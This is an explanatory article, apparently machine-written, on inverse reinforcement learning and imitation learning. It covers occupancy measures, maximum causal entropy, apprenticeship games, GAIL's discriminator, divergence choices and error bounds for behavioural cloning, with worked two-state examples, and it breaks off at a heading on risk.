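# Adversarial and Collaborative Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and the Instability of Occupancy-Measure Matching

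## What do imitation and inverse reinforcement learning set out to learn?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from recordings of an expert, which may be a person, such as a driver, or another program. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same recordings to look for a reward function, a numerical score for each action in each situation, under which the expert's behaviour is the best available or close to it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the difference as how an expert solves a task versus why the expert acts that way.

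Both approaches suit tasks that people can perform more easily than they can specify. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that writing a suitable reward by hand takes some work even for a robot that must insert a peg using only camera images. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) use driving as their example in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*. A driver's preferences plausibly depend on a few things, including speed, terrain and the position of other cars. It is hard to state how much each one counts, but recordings of good driving are plentiful.

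### The Markov decision process

Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has these parts:

- a set of states s, the situations that can arise, and a distribution p₀(s) over starting states;
- a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, which depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier;
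- a reward r(s,a);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t.

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one.

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. It is stationary if those probabilities do not change with time. The return of one run is the discounted sum of its rewards, Σ γ^t r(s_t,a_t), and the expected return of a policy is its average return over all the runs it could produce. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is known and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) sets up the inverse problem with data that contain the expert's states, actions and next states, but no rewards. The expert's policy, π_E, is known only through those data.

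### Actions, behaviour over time, or a reward

Behavioural cloning has the least ambitious aim, which is to copy the expert's actions. It fits a policy by supervised learning, using each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as the correct output. It needs no access to the environment, but small errors can compound once the learner drifts into states the expert never visited.

A second aim is to copy behaviour over time, so that the learner, acting on its own, reaches the same states as the expert and takes the same actions there, equally often. This standard is stricter because the learner's own actions determine which states it reaches. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argued for pursuing this aim directly. They pointed out that researchers were judging many IRL algorithms by the actions that the learned reward produced, so learning the reward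 seemed a computationally demanding extra step.

Recovering the reward is worth the extra step if someone wants to use it elsewhere. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that a learner with the expert's objective can work out new behaviour when the environment changes, whereas a copied policy may fail. But many rewards fit the same demonstrations. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since certain changes to a reward never alter the optimal policy. However, Gleave and Toyer warn that two rewards can agree wherever the expert went and still lead to different actions in states the demonstrations never reached.

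A learner can also learn from an expert without resembling it. Syed and colleagues required only that the learner do at least as well as the expert under the unknown reward. In their driving simulator, one expert drove fast but was mediocre at avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The expert scored an average of 8.25 across 10,000 random weightings of these three goals, and a policy that one of their algorithms learned from it averaged 9.83. The researchers helped the algorithm by specifying in advance that speed, safety and staying on the road were all desirable.

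### The occupancy measure

Copying behaviour over time requires a precise description of that behaviour. The usual one is the occupancy measure:

ρ_π(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

For each state-action pair, the occupancy measure adds up the probability that the policy visits that pair at each time step, discounting later steps. Multiplying by (1−γ) makes the values sum to 1. Ho and Ermon, like Syed and colleagues, leave out that factor, so their values are expected discounted visit counts and sum to 1/(1−γ).

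*Model Imitation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an equivalent reading, which treats the discount as a random horizon. If we run the policy and stop after each step with probability 1−γ, the state and action at which the run stops are distributed according to ρ_π. Each step is one decision, which does not always correspond to a fixed amount of clock time. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel and daily activities, cautions that occupancy over decisions counts visits, and that each visit must be weighted by its duration to give time spent.

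**Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure.** At time t the expected reward is the sum over all pairs of P(s_t = s, a_t = a) r(s,a). Multiplying by γ^t, adding over time and exchanging the order of the two sums gives

E_π[Σ_t γ^t r(s_t,a_t)] = (1/(1−γ)) Σ_{s,a} ρ_π(s,a) r(s,a)

Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same expected return under every reward of this form. A learner that exactly matches the expert's occupancy measure will also match the expert's expected return, even if the reward is unknown.

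**Flow constraints.** Not every set of numbers that sums to one is the occupancy measure of some policy, because the environment limits how a policy can move between states. The weight on a state must equal the weight that starts there plus the discounted weight that arrives from elsewhere:

Σ_a ρ(s,a) = (1−γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′)

The mobility review compares this to the conservation of traffic flow, with the starting distribution as the source. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that when the number of states is finite, the non-negative solutions form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Maximising a linear return over this shape is a linear program, a standard problem with fast solvers. Syed and colleagues built their method on this. On a grid of 256 by 256 cells, their linear program took 589 seconds to find a policy whose value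 was at least 95% of the expert's, while two versions of an earlier iterative algorithm took 1,470 and 1,874 seconds. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers gave the algorithms the transition probabilities and exact figures for the expert's performance instead of estimates from recordings.

**Recovering the policy.** Write ρ(s) for the total weight on state s, that is Σ_a ρ(s,a). A stationary policy picks actions in s with the same probabilities at every time step, so ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) ρ(s), and

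π(a|s) = ρ(s,a)/ρ(s) wherever ρ(s) > 0

Syed and colleagues also proved the converse, that any solution of the flow constraints is the occupancy measure of the policy this division gives. Ho and Ermon state the result as a one-to-one correspondence between policies and occupancy measures, which is strictly true only if the policies reach every state. Where ρ(s) is zero, the division is undefined, and policies that differ only in such states have the same occupancy measure.

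A small example shows all of this at work. Every run starts in state A, where the policy stays with probability 0.8 and leaves with probability 0.2. Leaving leads to B, an absorbing state, meaning that no action leads out of it. The discount is 0.9. The chance of still being in A after t steps is 0.8^t, so

ρ(A) = 0.1 × Σ (0.9 × 0.8)^t = 0.1/(1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.357

The policy stays in A with probability 0.8 and leaves with probability 0.2, so ρ(A, stay) ≈ 0.286 and ρ(A, leave) ≈ 0.071. The rest of the measure, ρ(B), is about 0.643. The flow constraint for A holds, since 0.1 from the start plus 0.9 × 0.286 from earlier stays is 0.357. If the reward is 1 per step in A and 0 in B, the expected return is 0.357/0.1, or about 3.57. Dividing ρ(A, stay) by ρ(A) recovers the policy's 0.8 probability of staying. If every run started in B, ρ(A) would be zero, and the occupancy measure would contain no information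 about what the policy does in A.

### Soft value functions and the softmax policy

Real experts sometimes take suboptimal actions, which a model that assumes they always act optimally cannot explain. Maximum causal entropy IRL, the framework that Gleave and Toyer explain, assumes that the expert maximises expected return plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus in a state is the entropy of the action choice, −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when the policy always takes the same action and largest when it takes all actions equally often. The bonus covers only the randomness of the expert's choices, because including the randomness of the environment would make the model favour actions just because their outcomes are uncertain.

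Three equations describe the best policy under this objective:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Q is the soft value of taking an action in a state, and V is the soft value of being in the state. The third equation is the softmax policy, which makes better actions more probable and gives every action a nonzero probability.

Kang's short proof considers a single state and finds the probabilities q_a that maximise Σ q_a Q(s,a) plus the entropy of q. Setting the derivative to zero makes log q_a equal to Q(s,a) plus a constant, so q_a is proportional to exp Q(s,a), and substituting this back gives the formula for V. V is called a "soft" maximum because it is never below the largest Q in the state and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. Q and V depend on each other, but each round of substituting one into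 the other shrinks any error to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated substitution leads to a unique solution. Econometricians derived the same equations from a different model, in which the value of each action receives a random shock and the agent always takes the action that is then best. Kang shows that, with suitably scaled shocks, the two models cannot be distinguished by observing states and actions.

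In the A/B example, a softmax policy that stays with probability 0.8 must have exp(Q(A, stay) − Q(A, leave)) = 4, a gap of about 1.39. Suppose that leaving has a reward of 0, and that B has a reward of 0 and only one action. Then Q(A, leave) = 0 and V(A) = −log 0.2 ≈ 1.61, and the first equation gives a reward for staying of 1.39 − 0.9 × 1.61, or about −0.06. The policy usually stays despite this negative reward because staying in A lets it choose again, and it receives an entropy bonus for each choice. If leaving instead has a reward of 1, a reward of about 0.04 for staying produces exactly the same policy. The probability of staying therefore does not determine the two rewards in A, even when B's reward is fixed at zero.

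### Measuring how far apart two behaviours are

With limited data the learner will not match the expert exactly, so it needs a measure of how far off it is. A divergence is a function of two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

and the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares each distribution with their average, m = (p+q)/2:

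JS(p,q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Take the policy above as the expert, and a learner that stays in A with probability 0.5.

| | Expert (stays 0.8) | Learner (stays 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| ρ(A, stay) | 0.286 | 0.091 |
| ρ(A, leave) | 0.071 | 0.091 |
| ρ(B) | 0.643 | 0.818 |

The KL divergence depends on direction. It is 0.155 from expert to learner and 0.115 from learner to expert. The JS divergence is symmetric, and here it is 0.032. If the learner never left A, the KL divergence from expert to learner would be infinite, because the expert spends time in B. The JS divergence is always at most log 2, about 0.69.

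The figure of 0.155 also shows how the first two aims differ. About 0.069 of it comes from the learner and the expert choosing actions differently in A, weighted by how often the expert is there. Behavioural cloning tries to reduce this part. The other 0.086 comes from the learner dividing its time among states differently from the expert.

### Training the reward and the policy

An algorithm that learns both a reward and a policy has to update each in response to the other, and researchers disagree about how to do this. In an adversarial formulation, the reward update widens the gap between the expert's return and the learner's, and the policy update narrows it. In a collaborative formulation, which most papers call non-adversarial, both updates improve a single measure of fit, such as the probability the policy assigns to the expert's actions.

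Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, favour the collaborative approach, arguing that adversarial training is unstable and that its results shift with small changes in settings. They also show that when the policy is fully optimal for the current reward, the expert's log-likelihood equals, up to a constant, the gap in entropy-adjusted return between expert and learner. The two approaches therefore differ mainly in how they optimise this quantity when the policy is only partly trained.

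Researchers still complain that adversarial methods are unstable. *DriveMLP* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, describes them as resource-intensive and unstable at scale, and uses a fixed reward based on distance from the expert's path. Other papers acknowledge the problem but keep adversarial training and try to improve it. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) searches for a better rule for turning the comparison with the expert into a reward, while *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds safeguards, including a cap on extreme rewards. Researchers disagree over whether to train the reward and the policy against each other and manage the instability, or to train them together.

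## How did inverse reinforcement learning become a game?

Demonstrations rarely determine the expert's reward. Abbeel and Ng responded in 2004 by looking for a policy that does as well as the expert under every reward in a chosen class, so that it would not matter which of those rewards the expert had. Syed and Schapire gave the idea an explicitly game-theoretic form in 2007. Both approaches go by the name apprenticeship learning. With rewards in place of the costs that Ho and Ermon use, the problem is

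min over π, max over r in R, of E_E[r] − E_π[r]

Here R is the class of rewards, and E_π[r] and E_E[r] are the average rewards under the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures. One player picks the reward under which the learner falls furthest short of the expert, and the other picks the policy that minimizes this worst shortfall. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss. If the value is zero or below, the learner does at least as well as the expert under every reward in R.

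Abbeel and Ng, like Syed and Schapire, used rewards that are weighted sums of features, r = Σ w_i f_i, where a feature might be a car's speed or its distance from the car ahead. This makes the worst reward easy for the reward player to find. Abbeel and Ng allowed any weight vector of length at most 1. The worst one points along the difference between the expert's and the learner's feature averages, and the gap is the Euclidean distance between those averages. Syed and Schapire required non-negative weights that sum to 1, so the worst reward has all its weight on the feature where the learner falls furthest behind.

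In the A/B example, suppose the expert stays in A with probability 0.8 and the learner stays with probability 0.5. One feature is 1 in A, and the other is 1 in B. The expert's feature averages are 0.357 and 0.643, and the learner's are 0.182 and 0.818. Abbeel and Ng's worst reward has weights of about 0.71 on A and −0.71 on B, which gives a gap of 0.248. Syed and Schapire's worst reward puts a weight of 1 on A, which gives a gap of 0.175.

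The choice of reward class matters when the expert is mediocre. Abbeel and Ng's class includes the negative of each of its rewards, so the worst-case gap between expert and learner can never fall below zero, and the learner can do no better than match the expert's feature averages. Non-negative weights make it possible for a learner to beat the expert on every feature, which is how the policy in Syed and colleagues' driving simulator could outperform the expert.

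These guarantees cover only rewards in the class. Ho and Ermon note that if no weighted sum of the chosen features explains the expert's behaviour well, the resulting policy need not resemble the expert at all.

### Maximum causal entropy as a Lagrangian

Many policies can share the expert's feature averages, so matching them does not determine which policy the learner should choose. Maximum causal entropy IRL picks the most random policy that matches them. Gleave and Toyer mention a justification based on a game in which an adversary may choose the true distribution from all those consistent with the data. In this game, the maximum-entropy choice minimises the expected log loss.

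Entropy is also useful in practice. Without it, some deterministic policy is always optimal for a fixed reward. In the example, that policy always stays or always leaves, so it can't match an expert that stays 80% of the time. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Of Moments and Matching* that a best response without entropy typically shifts rapidly as the reward changes instead of converging to a single policy.

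The problem is to maximise H(π), the average of −log π(a|s) under the learner's occupancy measure, subject to E_π[f_i] = E_E[f_i] for every feature. The standard way to handle such constraints is to multiply each one by a weight and add it to the objective:

L = H(π) + Σ w_i (E_π[f_i] − E_E[f_i])

Writing r for Σ w_i f_i turns this into

L(π,r) = E_π[r] + H(π) − E_E[r]

The original problem contained no reward. The reward comes from the weights on the mismatch between learner and expert. With a separate constraint for each state-action pair instead of each feature, each pair would have its own weight, so r could be any function of state and action.

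The policy player maximises L and the reward player minimises it, which is the apprenticeship game with an entropy bonus for the learner. The dual function G(r) is the largest value of L that any policy can reach for a given r, and the reward player minimises G. For a fixed r, the term E_E[r] is constant, so evaluating G(r) means solving an entropy-regularised reinforcement learning problem, whose solution is the softmax policy.

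Gleave and Toyer describe the classic algorithm, dual ascent, which repeats three steps:

1. Solve the soft value equations for the current reward and read off the softmax policy.
2. Run that policy forward to get its occupancy measure and feature averages.
3. Raise the weight of each feature that the expert has more of than the learner, and lower the others, in proportion to the difference.

For a reward that is linear in its weights, the third step also moves along the gradient of the demonstrations' likelihood.

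Suppose that in the A/B example each state-action pair has its own reward, all rewards start at zero, B has a single action, and the step size is 1.

| Reward updates so far | r(A, stay) | r(A, leave) | r(B) | Probability of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.835 |
| 1 | −0.050 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.783 |
| 2 | −0.030 | 0.003 | 0.027 | 0.804 |

With no reward, the policy stays 83.5% of the time, because staying lets it collect more entropy bonuses. That is more than the expert's 80%, so the first update lowers the reward for staying and raises the other two. The new policy overshoots slightly, the next update corrects it, and the probability approaches 0.8.

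Each row of the table required solving the reinforcement learning problem completely. This is almost instant with two states, but for a simulated robot it takes a long training run. Ho and Ermon object to dual ascent because it suits problems whose inner step takes little computation, whereas the inner step of IRL is a full reinforcement learning problem.

### From regularised IRL to occupancy matching

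Ho and Ermon wanted to find out which policy this two-stage process produces, in the hope of computing it directly. They let the reward be any function of state and action. So flexible a reward can overfit a small set of demonstrations, so they added a convex penalty ψ(r), called a regulariser. IRL then chooses the reward that maximises

E_E[r] − max over π of (E_π[r] + H(π)) − ψ(r)

and reinforcement learning finds the policy that is optimal for that reward. Their main result is that the final policy is the one that minimises

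ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) − H(π)

The function ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ, defined by ψ*(x) = max over r of Σ x(s,a) r(s,a) − ψ(r). With x = ρ_E − ρ_π, the sum is the expert's average reward minus the learner's. So ψ* is the largest gap between the two that any reward function can produce, after subtracting the penalty ψ(r). Running IRL and then reinforcement learning is therefore the same as choosing a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's, where the penalty ψ determines how closeness is measured.

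The proof treats the occupancy measure ρ, instead of the policy, as the thing to choose. Consider

M(ρ,r) = Σ (ρ_E − ρ) r − ψ(r) − H(ρ)

where H(ρ) is the entropy of the policy that ρ defines. For a fixed reward, M is convex in ρ, because the reward term is linear and entropy is concave. For a fixed ρ, M is concave in r. The valid occupancy measures form a closed, bounded and convex set. Under these conditions a minimax theorem guarantees that the order of play does not matter: maximising over r and then minimising over ρ gives the same value as the reverse. IRL corresponds to choosing r first, and occupancy matching to choosing ρ first. The two solutions together form a saddle point. Since entropy is strictly concave, only one occupancy measure is optimal against the reward that IRL finds, and it must be the one that occupancy matching finds.

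The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and allows any policy. Once a neural network represents the policy, the problem is no longer convex in the parameters being trained.

Different penalties recover older methods. If ψ is constant, ψ* is infinite unless the two occupancy measures are identical, so the learner must match the expert exactly. In a large environment, however, a finite set of demonstrations leaves most state-action pairs unvisited, and a learner that matched the demonstrations exactly could never visit those pairs. If ψ is zero for rewards inside a class R and infinite outside it, the result is the apprenticeship game over R with an entropy bonus. This method scales to large problems but imitates the expert exactly only with very carefully chosen features.

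### The discriminator

Ho and Ermon proposed a penalty that allows any positive reward and adapts to the demonstrations:

ψ(r) = E_E[r − log(1 − e^(−r))] if r > 0 everywhere, and infinity otherwise

The penalty on an expert state-action pair is smallest when its reward is log 2, or about 0.69, and grows without limit as the reward approaches zero. Substituting this ψ into the definition of the conjugate cancels the term Σ ρ_E r and leaves

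max over r of Σ ρ_E log(1 − e^(−r)) − Σ ρ_π r

Now define D = 1 − e^(−r), which lies between 0 and 1 and rises with r. Then −r = log(1 − D), and the expression becomes

max over D of E_E[log D] + E_π[log(1 − D)]

This is the objective for training a classifier to separate the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, where D(s,a) is the probability it assigns to the pair having come from the expert. A generative adversarial network (GAN) uses the same objective to train one network to produce data, such as images, and another to distinguish them from real ones. In imitation, the learner's occupancy measure replaces the generated images, and the expert's replaces the real ones.

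Finding the best discriminator is a separate problem for each state-action pair. Setting the derivative ρ_E/D − ρ_π/(1 − D) to zero gives

D*(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) / (ρ_E(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a))

Kang substitutes D* back into the objective and obtains −log 4 + 2 JS(ρ_E, ρ_π). A policy that minimises this expression therefore minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between ρ_E and ρ_π, and when the two match perfectly, D* is ½ everywhere.

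For the expert and learner in the A/B example, D* is 0.759 for staying in A, and 0.44 both for leaving A and for being in B. The corresponding rewards, −log(1 − D*), are 1.42 and 0.58. They correctly encourage the learner, which stays only half the time, to stay more. But a policy that fully optimized these rewards would almost never leave A, unlike the expert. Ho and Ermon therefore describe the discriminator as a local guide, useful for the next step from the current policy. Kang makes the related point that the log-odds of D* equal the logarithm of the density ratio ρ_E/ρ_π, which depends on the current learner and is not the expert's reward. Recovering a transferable reward requires more structure, such as that of the later method adversarial IRL (AIRL).

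### The GAIL loop

Ho and Ermon called their algorithm generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In the notation used here, with D high for the expert, it runs as follows:

```
input: expert state-action pairs, policy π_θ, discriminator D_w
repeat
    run π_θ in the environment and record its state-action pairs
    take one gradient step on w to increase
        mean of log D_w(s,a) over expert pairs
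      + mean of log(1 − D_w(s,a)) over learner pairs
    set r(s,a) = −log(1 − D_w(s,a))
    take one trust-region step on θ to increase
        E_π[r] + λ H(π)
```

The policy step uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits the average KL divergence between the old and new policies over the sampled states so that noise in the estimated gradient doesn't move the policy too far. The constant λ sets the strength of the entropy bonus.

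In practice, GAIL differs from dual ascent mainly in the policy step. Dual ascent trains a policy to optimality before each change to the reward, while GAIL alternates small improvements to the policy with small updates to the discriminator. Ho and other colleagues had already alternated this way earlier in 2016, but with linear rewards, for which the worst case has a simple formula. GAIL replaced the formula with a neural network. The saddle point is the same whether the policy player takes small steps or best-responds each time. The minimax theorem shows that the saddle point exists, but not that alternating small steps will reach it.

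Swamy and colleagues distinguish dual from primal methods by which player changes gradually. In dual methods, including maximum entropy IRL and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the reward changes gradually and the policy is a best response to it. In primal methods, which they say include GAIL, the policy changes gradually and the reward is a best response to it. GAIL as Ho and Ermon wrote it only approximates this, since the discriminator also takes one step at a time.

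Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a 3D humanoid walk. They trained the experts with TRPO on each task's true cost function and recorded trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each. They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and with the two apprenticeship methods, which used the same network architecture and amount of interaction with the environment as GAIL.

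On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. On Ant, a four-legged walker, both apprenticeship methods did worse than choosing actions at random, which fits the argument that a small class of rewards cannot describe complex behaviour. Behavioural cloning needed less data than GAIL on Reacher, an arm that must touch a target.

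GAIL used few demonstrations but a lot of simulation, about as much as TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true costs. That is still far less than dual ascent, which would need a training run at every reward update. Entropy makes the solution unique in Ho and Ermon's proof, but in their experiments they set the entropy weight λ to zero on every task except Reacher.

### Other rewards, other distances

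The Jensen-Shannon divergence is only one possible result. Each restriction or penalty on the reward player produces its own measure of distance between the expert and the learner:

| What the reward player may choose | What the policy player minimises |
|---|---|
| Any reward, with no penalty | Infinite unless the occupancy measures are equal |
| Weighted sums of features, weight vector of length at most 1 | Euclidean distance between feature averages |
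| Weighted sums of features, non-negative weights summing to 1 | Largest shortfall on any one feature |
| Any positive reward, with GAIL's penalty | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
| Rewards with penalties built from other classification losses | Other f-divergences |
| Rewards that change no faster than the distance between points | Wasserstein distance |

An f-divergence has the form Σ q f(p/q), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The KL and Jensen-Shannon divergences are examples. GAIL's penalty comes from the logistic loss, the usual loss for training a two-class classifier. Ho and Ermon proved that any strictly decreasing convex loss yields a penalty in the same way, and that each such penalty gives an f-divergence.

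The apprenticeship distances belong to a different family, the integral probability metrics. Such a metric is the largest difference between a function's averages under two distributions, over all functions in a fixed class. The Wasserstein distance, also in this family, is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, where effort counts both how much probability moves and how far. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with f-divergences, which compare the two densities separately at each point. If the expert always occupies one position on a line and the learner always occupies another, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 however far apart they are. The Wasserstein distance equals the distance between the positions, so it shrinks as the learner approaches. However, someone must first define a sensible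 distance between states and actions.

### Matching rewards or matching Q-values

All the games so far compare rewards added up along whole trajectories. Swamy and colleagues showed that a learner can also match the expert on Q-values, the expected future reward after an action. They work with tasks of T steps, no discounting and no entropy bonus, and in each of their games an adversary picks a function f(s,a) to expose the largest difference between the expert and the learner:

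- **Rewards.** The learner and the expert each generate their own trajectories, and the game compares the total of f along them. The learner needs access to the environment.
- **Off-policy Q-values.** At states the expert visited, the game compares f for the expert's action with f for the learner's. Recorded demonstrations are enough.
- **On-policy Q-values.** At states the learner visits, the game compares f for the learner's action with f for the action the expert would take there. The learner needs the environment and an expert who answers queries.

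The Q-value games are based on the performance difference lemma, under which the gap in return between two policies equals a sum of one-step differences. Each difference is how much better the first policy's action is than the second's at a state the first policy visits, measured by the second policy's Q-values. The lemma can be applied with the expert's states and the learner's Q-values, or with the learner's states and the expert's Q-values.

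GAIL, maximum entropy IRL and Abbeel and Ng's method all match rewards. Behavioural cloning matches off-policy Q-values, as does ValueDICE, an adversarial method that can train on demonstrations alone. DAgger, which repeatedly asks the expert to label states the learner has reached, matches on-policy Q-values.

Suppose a learner solves its game to within an average error of ε per step, with f scaled to a common range. Swamy and colleagues proved that its return can fall short of the expert's by an amount of order εT when it matches rewards, and of order εT² when it matches off-policy Q-values. In their cliff example, a single wrong action leaves the learner in a bad state for the rest of the run. Let T be 100 and ε be 0.001. In the reward game, a fall adds error at nearly every later step, so a learner that falls with probability 0.001 already reaches the permitted average error, and its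 expected loss is about 0.1. The off-policy game compares the learner with the expert only in states the expert visits, so a fall adds error at just one step. The learner can fall with probability 0.1 before the average error reaches 0.001, and its expected loss is about 10.

For on-policy Q-values, the bound is of order εHT, where H is roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake. If recovery is quick, querying the expert gives a guarantee similar to that of matching rewards. In the cliff example, recovery is impossible, so H is about as large as T and the bound is no better than the off-policy one.

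Reward matching has a stronger guarantee but requires solving a harder optimisation problem. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a tree in which every action leads to a new state. With two actions at each of 20 steps, a learner that matches rewards must in the worst case search among all 1,048,576 possible trajectories. A learner that matches Q-values on a fixed set of states makes 20 separate choices between two actions.

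## What does an occupancy measure capture, and what does it miss?

A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly earns the expert's expected return under every reward of the form r(s,a). In practice the match is only approximate. Let ε be the L1 distance between the two occupancy measures, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all state-action pairs. Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, so

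|gap in return| = (1/(1−γ)) |Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π) r| ≤ ε R_max/(1−γ)

for every reward that stays between −R_max and R_max. The learner gets this guarantee without finding out which reward the expert has, and a matched occupancy does not reveal it.

In the A/B example, where the expert stays in A with probability 0.8 and the learner with probability 0.5, ε is about 0.39. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the returns can differ by at most 3.9. A reward of 1 per step in A and 0 in B gives a gap of 1.75. A reward of 1 for staying in A and −1 for everything else gives a gap of exactly 3.9, so a tighter bound would require restricting the reward.

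### How cloning compares

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) compare this bound with the standard one for behavioural cloning in *Matching Multiple Experts*. Cloning controls a different error, ε_c, which is the average L1 distance between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities in the states the expert visits. The return gap is then at most ε_c R_max/(1−γ)². The extra factor of 1/(1−γ) appears because one wrong action can affect every later step. In the A/B example, ε_c is about 0.21, which gives a bound of 21. This bound is useless because returns built from rewards between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 20 when γ = 0.9.

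For a task of T steps, Swamy and colleagues proved bounds that show the same difference, of order εT for matching rewards and εT² for cloning.

For a long time researchers took the quadratic bound as a reason to prefer methods that interact with the environment or the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning can avoid it if the learner minimises the log loss, the sum of −log π(a|s) over the demonstrated actions. Their result for a task of any length requires three conditions:

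- the expert is deterministic;
- the expert's policy is among the N candidates that the learner chooses from;
- N does not grow with the length of the task, which usually means that the policy uses the same parameters at every step.

With n demonstrations and a maximum total reward of R, the return gap is then at most 8R log(2N/δ)/n with probability 1−δ. For N = 1,000,000 candidates, n = 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, this bound is 14% of R, however long the task lasts. If R grows in proportion to T, the bound does too.

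The proof bounds the probability that learner and expert would choose differently at least once during a whole run, rather than the error at each step. Until their first disagreement they follow the same path, so this probability is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control. A run without a disagreement loses no reward, and a run with one loses at most R. Minimising the log loss amounts to fitting the distribution of whole trajectories, so the probability of any disagreement is of order log N/n. The classical argument for the quadratic bound instead takes an average error per step of about log N/n and multiplies it by T to get the probability of an error somewhere in the run.

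The bounds for rewards between 0 and 1 per step are, leaving out constants and smaller terms:

| Condition | Return gap |
|---|---|
| Occupancy measures differ by ε | εT |
| Learner errs with average probability ε in the expert's states | εT² |
| Log-loss cloning, deterministic expert, shared parameters | T log N / n |
| Log-loss cloning, deterministic expert, separate parameters for each step (N candidates per step) | T² log N / n |
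| Log-loss cloning, stochastic expert, shared parameters | T √(log N / n) |

The first two rows are for a learner that has already reached an error of ε, while the others give the amount of data a learner needs, so the two groups are hard to compare directly. The last row implies that learning from a stochastic expert can take a number of demonstrations proportional to T², and Foster and colleagues proved that no algorithm does better in the worst case, even if it can query the expert. This number falls to order T if no single action changes the expert's expected future reward by much.

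Their experiments agree with the theory where its conditions hold. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, with rewards rescaled to keep the expert's total constant, the gap did not grow noticeably with the length of the task. It did grow when the learner had to close sequences of brackets, which the researchers attribute to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert. The learner always had the same network architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy. Nobody can guarantee this when the demonstrator is human. If the best policy the learner can represent still errs at a fixed rate, the gap can again grow with the square of the task's length.

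### An expert that remembers its first choice

A policy is memoryless, or Markovian, if its action probabilities depend only on the current state. Suppose an expert chooses between L and R twice, and the state at the second choice does not record the first. The expert picks L twice or R twice, each with probability ½, so it picks L half the time at each step.

A memoryless policy that picks L with probability ½ has the same occupancy measure, with or without discounting. But its two choices are independent:

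| | LL | LR | RL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Memoryless copy | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |

If L and R are two patterns of cutlery and the task is to lay a matching knife and fork, the expert always succeeds, but the copy lays a mixed pair half the time. No reward of the form r(s,a) can express this task, because whether the second choice is right depends on the first. The return-gap bound therefore doesn't apply.

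The occupancy measure does not show which events occur together in the same run. If L gives a reward of 1 and R gives 0, both policies have an average total reward of 1. The expert's total is 0 or 2, so its variance is 1. The copy's total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so its variance is ½. Each choice contributes ¼ to the variance in both cases. The remaining ½ in the expert's variance comes from the correlation between its choices.

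*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) proves that for any policy in a discounted MDP, some memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure. Dividing ρ(s,a) by ρ(s) recovers this memoryless policy from the occupancy measure. The paper's example has a single state and two actions, one that repeats the state and one that ends the run. The original policy repeats a fixed number of times and then stops. If it repeats twice and γ = 0.9, the memoryless policy repeats with probability 1.9/2.71, or about 0.70. The original always takes three actions, while the memoryless policy takes exactly three in about 15% of its runs and stops immediately in about 30%.

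The theorem lets researchers extend results about expected return from memoryless policies to policies with memory. It also covers runs collected from a group of policies, which Laroche and colleagues treat as the output of a single policy that picks one of the group at random before each run. The two-choice expert could thus be a pool of two people, one who always picks L and one who always picks R. Their pooled demonstrations are not memoryless, even though each person is.

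If the expert is memoryless, its occupancy measure determines its policy in every state it visits, so an exact match also reproduces its distribution of runs. This can fail when the demonstrations depend on information missing from the state. Behavioural cloning has the same weakness, since a memoryless clone of the two-choice expert would also learn to pick L half the time.

### Risk

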